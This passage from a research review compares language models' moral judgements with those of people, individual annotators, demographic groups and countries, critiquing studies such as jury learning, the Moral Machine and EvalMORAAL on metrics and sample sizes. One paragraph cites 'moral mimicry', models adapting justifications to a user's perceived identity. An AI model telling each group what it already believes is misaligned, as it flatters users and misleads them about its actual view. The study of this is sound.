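Fine-tuning fixed some of this. The researchers collected 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller open models on each person's first 30 and tested them on the last 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of the decisions before training and 77% after. When the coin was an option, it improved from 45% to 66%. A decision tree, a much simpler statistical model, did about as well after training on the same data (78% and 64%). The language models also began to choose the coin, which none of them had done before training.

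More than 60% of the fine-tuned models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not teach a model when indecision is appropriate. But the models' input described only the two patients, not the person whose decision they were predicting. If everyone flipped a coin a quarter of the time regardless of the pair, a model that flipped equally often could do no better than chance, and 75% of its flips would be in cases where the person had picked a patient.

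Other results in the same paper suggest that decisions do depend on who is making them. A small neural network trained on 20 decisions by one person predicted 82% of that person's other decisions, or 76% with the coin as an option. The same kind of network trained on everyone's decisions together predicted 77% and 67%. The comparison is rough because the two tests divide the data differently. Still, it points to consistent differences between people, including in how readily they choose the coin, and carelessness would not produce those. Seeing a person's earlier decisions did little to help language models predict the others. GPT-4o's accuracy on the two-way choice fell from 61% to 57% when the prompt included 20 of them.

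### "Hard to say" about court opinions

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) found models that did hesitate where people disagreed. Three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion interprets the law by its text or by its purpose. Each question had two opposing answers and a third, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time.

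Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same questions. All ten chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three differed. For seven of the ten, the most common mismatch was that the model gave no definite answer where an annotator had taken a side. The kidney study found the reverse, with people more reluctant than models to take a side.

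The association is partly built in, because a three-way split across three possible answers means that one annotator also chose "Unknown/Hard to Say". An opinion that offers little evidence on a question would make both people and models more likely to choose that answer.

The tasks also differ. The legal questions are about what a judge wrote, so "hard to say" means the text lacks evidence, which a model can check. The kidney task requires a decision, and further reading would not supply any missing information. The kidney responses also gave the models less of a pattern to follow, since people used the coin about equally often across the pairs.

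Instructions may matter just as much. Zheng and colleagues told their models when to use the third answer and when not to, for instance to use it when the evidence on each side was balanced. The kidney prompt listed "Flip a coin" between the two patients with no explanation of what it was for. The models differed too, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku in one study and their 2026 successors in the other. No model was tested in both studies, so the published results cannot separate the effect of newer models from that of clearer instructions.

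The findings need not conflict. The kidney study mainly compares how often people and models decline to choose, while the court study tests whether models decline more often on questions that divide people. Suppose people flip the coin on 20% of easy pairs and 30% of hard ones, and a model does so on 1% and 4%. The model is far too decisive by the first comparison but responds to difficulty as it should by the second.

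## Minority groups and individual judges

When people disagree because their values differ, the disagreement may be between groups, which a comparison with the whole population will hide. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators belong to group A, where 90% call an act acceptable, and 20 belong to group B, where 10% do. Overall, 74% accept the act (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). A model that accepts it in 74% of runs matches the population, but its rate is 16 percentage points below group A's and 64 points above group B's.

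Changing how often the model accepts the act only moves the error around:

| Model accepts the act in | Gap to population | Gap to A | Gap to B | Average of the group gaps, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% of runs | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 90% of runs | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50% of runs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first model is best for the population as a whole, the second has the lowest average gap, and the third serves its worst-served group better than the other two serve theirs. Whether B's view deserves that much protection is a moral question that we can't settle with arithmetic. A model given each user's group could match both groups, but its answers would then mostly repeat what the user's own group already thinks.

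### Four measures and the data they need

*Group distance* is the distributional gap for one group at a time, and *worst-group distance* is the largest of these gaps:

worst-group distance = max over groups g of TV(people in g, model).

The gap for the first model in the table is 0.64. Both measures require knowing the annotators' backgrounds and having enough members of each group judge the same items. If a share p comes from n people, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For B's 20 annotators that is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or about 0.07, so a gap of 0.64 is too large to be due to chance.

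Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the noise floor is higher for small groups. At a 50 to 50 split, the noise floor is 0.04 with 100 people from the group and 0.12 with 11, even with unlimited runs of the model. Adding items doesn't lower these figures. The smallest group will therefore tend to look worst served even if the model matches every group's judgements equally well, unless the researcher compares each gap with the noise floor for that group.

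*Individual accuracy* is how often a model correctly predicts a particular person's verdicts, usually after seeing some of that person's other verdicts. It needs many verdicts from each person, whereas group distance needs many people for each item. If a model correctly predicts 16 of a person's 20 remaining verdicts, its 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A researcher can compare two methods by averaging over many people, but can't tell much about how well either method works for any one person.

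The fourth measure is *coherence across items*, or how one person's answers to different items are related. Suppose that groups A and B accept a second act at the same rates as the first, and that within each group a person's verdicts on the two acts are independent. Then 65% of people accept both acts and 17% reject both. A model that judges each act in a separate run and accepts it 74% of the time matches the population's acceptance rate for each act, but it accepts both only 55% of the time and rejects both 7% of the time. The correlation between the two verdicts is 0.53 among people and 0 in the model.

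To measure coherence, the same people must judge all the items, and the model must answer them together, for example in one conversation. With 100 people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, and 20 items give 190 correlations to compare. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' moral answers vary little and only weakly reproduce the expected links between answers.

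### Eleven models and 100 annotators

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studied which groups of people models match most closely. It used 400 rules of thumb, such as "You should always help out your family with money". Earlier researchers had recruited 100 US crowd workers, 50 of whom assessed each rule. Galarnyk and colleagues put the same question to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

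The question was what portion of people would probably agree with the rule. The five possible answers were under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90% and over 90%, which the researchers numbered from 0 to 4. Their *Absolute Distance Alignment Metric*, or ADA-Met, is

ADA-Met = |m − s|,

where m is the most common answer in a group and s is the model's answer. They average this over all the rules, so lower is better. If two answers tie for most common, m is halfway between them, and a model that refuses to answer scores 4.

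Suppose 25 women assess the rule about family and money. Eleven choose 75–90%, eight choose 50% and six choose over 90%, so m is 3. A model that answers 50% scores 1, even though eight women gave the same answer. The metric accounts for the order of the answers but, like a majority label, ignores all except the most common one. When two answers tie, a model can get a perfect score with an answer that nobody gave, which is also a flaw of using an average.

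| | Closest group, with number of models | Annotators in these groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women 6, men 5 | 56, 44 |
| Age | 18–29: 9, 30–39: 2 | 26, 38 |
| Income | $75,000–100,000: 8, under $30,000: 3 | 15, 24 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree 9, none 2 | 62, 38 |
| Marital status | Never married 11 | 56 |
| Children | None 11 | 64 |

*The groups that the 11 models matched most closely, from Galarnyk and colleagues.*

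Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align most with younger, wealthier adults. The result for age is fairly consistent, but the result for income is less so, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models were closest to the lowest income group. The results for age, marriage and children may also reflect a single difference, since young adults are less likely to have married or had children. For education, marriage and children, the group that most models matched best was also the largest, as one would expect if noise were raising the scores of smaller groups.

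The published tables name only the group closest to each model, without its lead over the next group or a margin of error. Some group will always be closest, even if its lead is tiny. Only 11 annotators were over 50, so about five or six of them assessed each rule. With so few people, their most common answer can easily be a minority view among over-50s generally when opinion is close. The data were too limited to compare racial groups, with 83 white annotators, two Black and two Asian.

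Prompt formatting also made a large difference. On rules from a confessions forum, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average distance from the annotators fell from 1.73 to 0.61 when the prompt included a table explaining the five answers. Llama-3.1-8B's distance rose from 0.77 to 2.56 when similar explanations appeared as ordinary text. Because formatting can change the results this much, it is risky to attribute a small difference between groups to their values.

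The annotators also agreed very little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.03 among people and between 0.11 and 0.16 among the models. Galarnyk and colleagues take the models' higher agreement as a sign that they may narrow the range of views. But if people's answers agree no better than chance, the most common answer among five people is mostly luck.

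These results are also limited as evidence about moral verdicts, because the annotators estimated how many *other* people would agree with a rule and did not give their own view. A close match with people under 30 therefore suggests that the model and young adults estimate public opinion similarly, but they could still judge the rules differently.

### Choosing a jury

Instead of comparing a model with groups, researchers can try to predict each annotator separately and combine the predictions openly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed this approach for judging whether online comments are toxic. Their dataset had 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When they counted every rating of 1 or more as "toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time. A majority vote would hide these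 disagreements, so their method leaves the decision about whose view counts to whoever uses the system:

1. Train a system to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. It works like a film recommender, combining the text with what it has learned about the annotator and the groups they belong to.
2. Choose who sits on a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men, or eight members of group A and four of group B.
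3. Draw annotators at random to fill the seats, predict their ratings and take the average.
4. Repeat step 3 with 100 juries and use the median of their averages as the verdict.

Suppose a comment's predicted rating is 0.6 for everyone in group A and 2.1 for everyone in group B. A jury with ten members from A and two from B gives an average of 0.85, which counts as not toxic. With eight from A and four from B, the average is 1.1, which counts as toxic. The software can search for the smallest change of seats that reverses a verdict, which shows a moderator how much the verdict depends on the jury's make-up. The make-up can also vary by topic, for example with more women judging comments about women.

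On new comments, the system's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave everyone the same prediction. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. They were the worst served of the four racial groups that Gordon and colleagues compared, and the gap in average error between the worst- and best-served groups shrank from 0.29 to 0.08.

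Some of this may not reflect differences in values. Some people rate everything harshly, and Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which shifting the predictions for each annotator up or down by a fixed amount made the predictions far more accurate. A system that learns only how strict someone is, and nothing about what they object to, would still predict their ratings better.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the proportion of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, and these comments divided annotators more than the others. The juries' make-up probably explains only part of this difference, because the jury system was also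 a better predictor in general and would have disagreed with the standard classifier on some comments even with a jury that mirrored the original pool. Running the same system with both kinds of jury would separate the two effects.

The method makes the choice of judges visible but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. Someone could fill a jury with bigots. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that others can object. The jurors also don't deliberate, so they can't change one another's minds.

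The study covers only toxicity. But in the kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues, a small network learned to predict one person's choices, which suggests that moral choices can be predictable in the same way. Kidney patients are an easy case, though, because a few numbers describe each one completely. A commenter's view of the sister could depend on any detail in her story, and 20 earlier verdicts may reveal little about which details matter to that person.

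### Whose feedback trains the model

Groups can also affect a model's behaviour earlier, when developers train it on people's ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants rated a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, but they did not judge moral dilemmas.

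The paper reports that men rated the replies "18% less toxic" than women did. The extended version (2025) gives this as an odds ratio of 0.82, which is a smaller difference than "18%" suggests. If half of the women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, so if 50% of white participants gave the better rating, 59% of Black participants would. Most of the other comparisons between groups found no clear difference.

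Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models separately on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by about 3 percentage points. Replies scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness when models were trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.

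But GPT-4o-mini gave all the final scores. Two human experts checked 50 of its assessments, and the researchers report 85% agreement. That agreement doesn't show that the different groups would accept GPT-4o-mini's standard. Black participants may well have trained a model to give replies that they find emotionally aware but that GPT-4o-mini would not rate that way. To find out, the researchers would need members of each group to rate the trained models, which would give a group distance instead of a single score.

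The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

*Reduction compared with the untrained models, from Ali and colleagues.*

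They conclude that disagreement carries information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The poor result for unanimous ratings has a simpler explanation. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, and discarding those left only about 260 to learn from. The amount of data can't explain why averages did better than single ratings, because each method leaves one rating per reply. But an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, and it doesn't record who disagreed or why. The success of averaging therefore supports collecting several ratings and using them all, but it is weaker evidence that the trained models learned minority views.

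Two other technical choices made a larger difference to toxicity than the 0.035 between training on women's and on men's ratings. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did (0.242 against 0.198). When models were trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, one standard training method reduced toxicity by 0.159 and another by only 0.020.

### Divided groups, stereotypes and small samples

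Groups A and B are unusually united. In more divided groups, membership can reveal little about a person's verdict. If 60% of one group and 45% of another accept an act, someone who knows these figures and a person's group will guess that person's verdict correctly only 60% or 55% of the time. In the toxicity data, knowing an annotator's groups reduced the average error only from 0.90 to 0.81, while also knowing the annotator's own ratings reduced it to 0.61. Ali and colleagues likewise found only modest agreement *within* groups, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44.

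This is a good reason not to treat a group's average as the view of its members, but comparing a model's distance from each group can still reveal unequal treatment. The standard toxicity classifier's error was a third larger for Black annotators than for Asian annotators, which disadvantages Black annotators even if they disagree with one another.

A more serious worry is that researchers who tell a model to answer as a member of a group may get a stereotype. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that GPT-4o judged people in moral dilemmas most harshly when playing someone from the authoritarian right, and more leniently when playing someone from the libertarian left. The paper notes that this fits moral foundations theory, but a caricature would fit it too. Ruling that out requires asking real people with those politics about the same dilemmas. Comparisons with real people give this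 worry some support. Models playing Democrats exaggerated Democrats' interest in a book, and giving models personas with an inferred age, gender and party leaning did not close the gap with the Reddit forum.

Using real answers in place of a group's name is a partial solution. It helped in the book survey, and jury learning relies on it. But a few examples in a prompt may not be enough. In the kidney study, language models that saw 20 of a person's choices predicted between 51% and 64% of the others, while a simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 77%. The examples therefore contained useful information that the language models did not use.

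A model may also guess a user's identity without being told to play a role. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their justifications to the user's perceived identity. If a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each group tends to believe, its distance from each group will be small. To find out whether the chatbot has a stable view, an evaluator should also ask the same questions without clues about the user.

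Small samples can hide real differences as well as create false ones. Only 18 participants in the study by Ali and colleagues used they/them pronouns. Their estimated odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 26% lower than women's. This difference is slightly larger in absolute terms than the statistically significant one between conservatives and liberals, but with 18 people it could easily be chance. The conservative group was larger partly because the researchers merged "conservative" with "rather conservative". This gave them 208 people instead of 98, but it assumed that the two kinds of conservative judge alike.

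Systems such as the one behind jury learning compensate for small samples by using data from similar annotators. Gordon and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on this data can erase the views that make a small group distinctive. Recruiting more people from small groups is safer but expensive. When a group is evenly split, estimating its verdict to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 people, so 12 groups would require more than 1,100 verdicts on every item.

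## Comparison across countries and languages

Most moral datasets come from annotators in the United States, so a model can match their judgements closely and still differ greatly from those of people elsewhere. Testing for this requires people in many countries to judge the same items. The largest collection of such judgements comes from a website about self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

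Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, asked users what a car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Users click on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other 12 include two each on age, sex, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. The software randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The experiment therefore measures nine preferences.

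The site collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, but its participants were self-selected. Awad and colleagues describe the sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want.

Their measure of each preference is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE:

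AMCE = P(spared, with the attribute) − P(spared, with the opposite attribute).

Both probabilities are averages over everything else that varies in the dilemmas. If users spare young characters 75% of the time and elderly ones 25% of the time, the AMCE for youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It would be 1 if they always spared the young, 0 if age made no difference and −1 if they always spared the elderly. The worldwide AMCE for age is 0.49. Only the preferences for sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer are similarly strong. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course are weak.

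An AMCE of 0.5 can describe very different populations. Everyone might spare the young three times in four, perhaps depending on who is crossing legally. Or half the users might always spare the young while the other half ignore age and so spare them about half the time. A manufacturer would probably want to know which is the case, since the second population includes many people who think age should not count.

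### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results. They found a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories). The preference for the young is weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

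Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled the nine effects so that countries varied equally on each. A preference on which countries hardly differ could therefore shape the clusters as much as one on which they differ widely. The clusters show which countries resemble one another, but not how far apart they are. Estimates for the smallest samples are also rough. If 101 people each complete one session, they judge 202 dilemmas about age, and an AMCE near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.12.

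Later work suggests that the differences between countries are mostly of degree. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same qualitative pattern appeared in every country, but its strength varied considerably.

### The same dilemmas for 52 models

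Kazuhiro Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in 2024. He found that the models largely shared people's preferences but tended to hold them in exaggerated form. There were exceptions, such as PaLM 2's preference for saving the smaller group. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, he and Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad extended the test to 52 models. They compared each model's nine AMCEs with the worldwide human ones by *Euclidean distance*:

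d = √(Σ(h_i − m_i)²),

where h_i is the human AMCE for preference i and m_i is the model's. GPT-4, for instance, differed from people by about 0.3 on species, number of lives, sex, law and fitness, and by 0.4 on pedestrians. These six gaps alone give √(5 × 0.3² + 0.4²), or about 0.78.

| Models | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.7–0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
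| GPT-4o and o1 (except o1-mini, 0.7) | 0.9–1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.9–1.1 |
| Claude 3 and 3.5 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 0.8–1.6 |
| Gemma, 2 to 27 billion parameters | 1.1–2.0 |
| *Coin toss* | *1.1–1.2* |

*Distances reported by Ahmad and Takemoto. The last row follows from their rounded human AMCEs.*

The study does not include a random-choice baseline, but adding one makes the other figures easier to interpret. A model that chose at random would have nine AMCEs of 0, so its distance from human judgements would be the square root of the sum of the squared human AMCEs. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, both at 1.2, were no closer to people than this baseline, and neither was the typical open model, with a median of 1.2. The median for open models with more than 10 billion parameters was 0.9, the same as for commercial models.

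The distance does not show whether a model's preferences are too weak or too strong. A model with every human preference at half strength would be about 0.6 away, as close as the best version of GPT-4, which errs mostly by exaggerating human preferences. A single distance can also hide a reversal. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and a later one favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). Because the human AMCE is about 0.1, the error fell only from 0.8 to 0.6.

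Newer versions of a model were often further from human judgements than older ones. GPT-4o was further away than GPT-4. The smallest Gemma model's distance rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then 2.0 over three releases, while the distance for Llama's smaller models fell from 1.1 to 0.8 and then rose to 1.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further away than Claude 3 Haiku. Ahmad and Takemoto mention architecture and training methods as possible causes but did not test any. There is no obvious reason to expect steady improvement, because developers do not train chatbots to choose accident victims the way visitors to a website would.

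Some of the distance may come from training that developers would defend. The human averages favour fit people over overweight ones and executives over homeless people. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had the opposite preferences, and those two gaps make up more than half of their squared distance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age. A model that followed this rule, with AMCEs of 0 for age, sex, fitness and status, would still be about 0.6 from people even if it matched them exactly on everything else.

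The exaggeration partly reflects the narrow spread of model answers. A model that always makes the more common choice gets an AMCE of 1. To match the human AMCE for age, it would have to save the elderly in a quarter of cases, and the AMCE would not show whether it chose those cases for good reasons or at random.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Ahmad and Takemoto's benchmark is a single worldwide average, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, used the Moral Machine's country results to test whether models match people better in some languages than in others. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages and presented each dilemma's two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. To stop models from refusing, they began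 each answer with a phrase saying that the car "should save...", which the model had to complete.

Jin and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, on six of the nine preferences. For each preference, they recorded how often a model chose the expected side, such as the young over the elderly. Very few models matched people well overall. Alignment varied significantly between languages, but it was not clearly worse in languages with little training text. The researchers call this encouraging, but it is only mildly so because most of the scores were poor.

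The human data in this comparison are weaker than one might expect from the number of languages, because the Moral Machine was available in only ten. A Swahili speaker in Kenya must have used it in another language or relied on the pictures, so model answers in Swahili are compared with human choices made without Swahili text.

### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

A model may judge a dilemma differently in Chinese than in English because it interprets the translated text differently, or because it reasons differently when it writes its reasoning in Chinese. Testing it once entirely in each language cannot separate these explanations. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) adds the two mixed conditions, in which the dilemma is in one language and the reasoning is in the other. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support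 their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

Suppose that a model condemns the writer in the following shares of dilemmas:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 50% | 43% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 47% | 39% |

The usual test would compare 50% with 39%, a gap of 11 points. The method measures the effect of the dilemma's language by comparing the rows within each column, which gives gaps of 3 and 4 points, or 3.5 on average. It measures the effect of the reasoning language by comparing the columns within each row, which gives gaps of 7 and 8 points, or 7.5 on average.

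Li and colleagues ran nine models through all four conditions, using 847 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as the sister's case and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. The average effect was 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the dilemma's language. The method ignores the direction of each gap, so random changes would also push both figures above zero. But if 15% of a model's verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas flipped at random, its overall rate would typically move by only about one point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either figure. The ratio stayed at about two to one when the researchers translated the dilemmas with Google Translate instead of a language model.

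"Reasoning language" here means the language in which a model writes out its reasoning, and the computation behind that text is not visible. The instruction may also do more than switch languages. One version begins "You are a native Chinese speaker", which could prompt the model to imagine what a Chinese person would think. Li and colleagues ran a control experiment on style because a persona could produce a similar shift. Requesting Chinese reasoning without mentioning a speaker is one way to separate the effect of the language from that of the persona.

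They also compared 13 models with human labels, and nearly all the models were more lenient. On average, the models condemned the writer in 39.6% of the Reddit dilemmas and 29.7% of the Chinese ones, compared with 53.6% and 50% in the human labels. These human rates don't show how strict either population is, because the researchers filtered both collections and converted the Chinese one from multiple-choice questions. They didn't have Chinese readers judge the Reddit dilemmas, so it's impossible to say whether a model that becomes more lenient in Chinese is moving towards Chinese opinion or away from it.

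People's moral judgements can also depend on the language they are using. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which bilinguals judged dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often accepting more harm for the greater good. Some inconsistency between languages is human, but that hardly makes it desirable in an AI system that advises people.

### Why a language is not a culture

Spanish speakers do not form one moral group, though researchers often treat a question in Spanish as a way of asking for their views. In the Moral Machine results, Spain is in the Western cluster beside Portugal, while Latin American countries form their own group in the Southern cluster. Where Spain and Latin America differ, a model that gives the same answers to everyone who writes in Spanish can't match both.

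Awad and colleagues also found the same three clusters among users who relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions. Translated descriptions therefore cannot be the source of the clusters, but these users' native languages could still have influenced their judgements. Spain's position is better evidence that a shared language does not lead to shared judgements.

A model's answers may also change with language for reasons unrelated to culture. It may perform less well in one language, or its developers may have done most of its safety training in a different one. To separate language from culture, a researcher could ask the model about the moral judgements of people in Spain and Mexico, in both Spanish and English. If the answers change with the country but not the language, the model is using information about the two countries. If they change only with the language, calling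 the result "cultural alignment" would be misleading.

### Predicting national surveys

When the prompt names a country, the model's task is to predict that country's moral views. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) had 20 models recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to 1. They correlated the scores with national averages from the World Values Survey (19 topics in 55 countries) and a Pew Research Center survey (eight topics in 39 countries).

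Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.90 on the World Values Survey and GPT-4o reached 0.89, while o1-mini had the lowest, at 0.67. Results also depended on the survey, with Llama-3.3-70B scoring 0.75 on the World Values Survey and 0.88 on Pew's. The average correlation across models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world.

The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because topics differ from one another as well as between countries. Consider a model that gives the same answers for every country:

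| | Country A | Country B | Model, for both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Abortion | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Divorce | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Across these six country-topic pairs, the model's scores correlate with people's at 0.93, although they contain no information about how the two countries differ. Subtracting each topic's worldwide average from both sets of scores before correlating them would reveal this. The correlation would then test whether a model correctly predicts that one country accepts divorce more readily than another.

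The regional gap is also ambiguous. If people in a country condemn most of the behaviours in the survey, the country's average ratings lie close together, which by itself lowers the correlation, as with the reworded items from Schröder and colleagues. If the errors are random with standard deviation e and the national averages have standard deviation s, the expected correlation is s / √(s² + e²). With e = 0.25, it is 0.81 for s = 0.35 and 0.62 for s = 0.20. A difference in range could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Mohammadi and colleagues found, even if the predictions were equally accurate everywhere. Reporting the average error for each region would show whether models are less accurate about non-Western countries, which is quite plausible given their training data.

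Scoring missing answers as neutral adds another distortion. Mohammadi and colleagues score "don't know" and refusals as 0, the middle of the scale, so that a lack of opinion will not skew the average, but this pulls the average towards 0. If everyone who answers says that a behaviour is never justifiable and 20% decline to answer, the national average becomes −0.8 instead of −1, so a country where people avoid talking about a topic will look more tolerant of it.

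National averages also hide disagreement within each country. In the Pew data, "morally acceptable" counts as 1, "unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0. A country split evenly between the first two therefore gets the same average as one where everybody thinks the behaviour is not a moral issue.

Nationality, like membership of a group within one country, may be a weak predictor of a person's verdict. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another accept an act, two people from different countries disagree 52% of the time, only slightly more than the 48% for two people from the same country.

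### The morals people draw from stories

Surveys fix both the question and the possible answers. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave people and models a more open task, stating the moral of a story. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share. The researchers took a summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, including Egypt, Korea and Brazil, and used machine translation to produce each summary in 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each version, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task in the role of native speakers from the relevant countries.

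To compare morals, Wu and Piper used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then scored how similar the lists were, with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o and Gemini produced morals that were close to people's, and human judges preferred them. But the models' morals varied markedly less between languages than people's did, and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values. For the Egyptian novel, GPT-4o wrote in both Arabic and Czech that the search for truth and freedom takes courage. Two of the more similar human answers came from an Italian reader, who decided that life gets its meaning from one's passions, and a Dutch reader, who decided that the search for meaning is not a straight line.

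Most of the variety missing from the models' morals is probably ordinary variation between individuals rather than cultural difference. Morals by people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. People therefore varied almost as much within a language as between languages. A fairer test of cultural sensitivity would sample each model several times per language and check whether its morals are slightly more alike within a language than between languages, as people's are.

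The human answers may also look more varied than they are. Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the morals for resembling AI output too closely, and replaced them with new ones. This was reasonable, as some participants may well have used a chatbot, but it also removed answers from people who thought of the same lesson as the models. They report that including the discarded morals did not undermine their results.

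### Making the comparison sound

A difference in alignment between two languages means little unless the translated items are equivalent. Jin and colleagues had crowd workers check translations in 44 of their 107 languages. Li and colleagues had two bilingual speakers check samples and used software to compare the meaning of the originals and the translations. Such software may miss small changes in wording that have large effects on moral judgements. Schröder and colleagues changed people's verdicts by replacing "shame" with "shave", and a translation error that small can have little effect on the overall similarity score. Bilingual readers should therefore check the details on which a verdict depends, such as whether somebody made a promise or only expressed a hope.

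Researchers can also test whether translation affects people's answers. Wu and Piper checked whether readers of an original summary agreed with one another more than readers of a translation did, and found no significant difference. However, only 14 of their 196 texts were in the original language, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. A stronger test would randomly assign bilingual people to read either version of each dilemma.

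Scale points also need to mean the same thing in every country. If people in one country avoid the ends of a ten-point scale, they may tick 2 where people elsewhere with the same opinion tick 1. A one-point difference on every topic probably comes from answering habits, while a difference only on divorce more likely reflects opinion. Having everyone rate the same few clearly described cases helps measure these habits. The Moral Machine largely avoids the problem because its users only choose between two outcomes. *EvalMORAAL* compares answers to different questions on different scales, since people in the World Values Survey rated how "justifiable" a behaviour is from 1 to 10, while the models rated how acceptable it is from −1 to 1.

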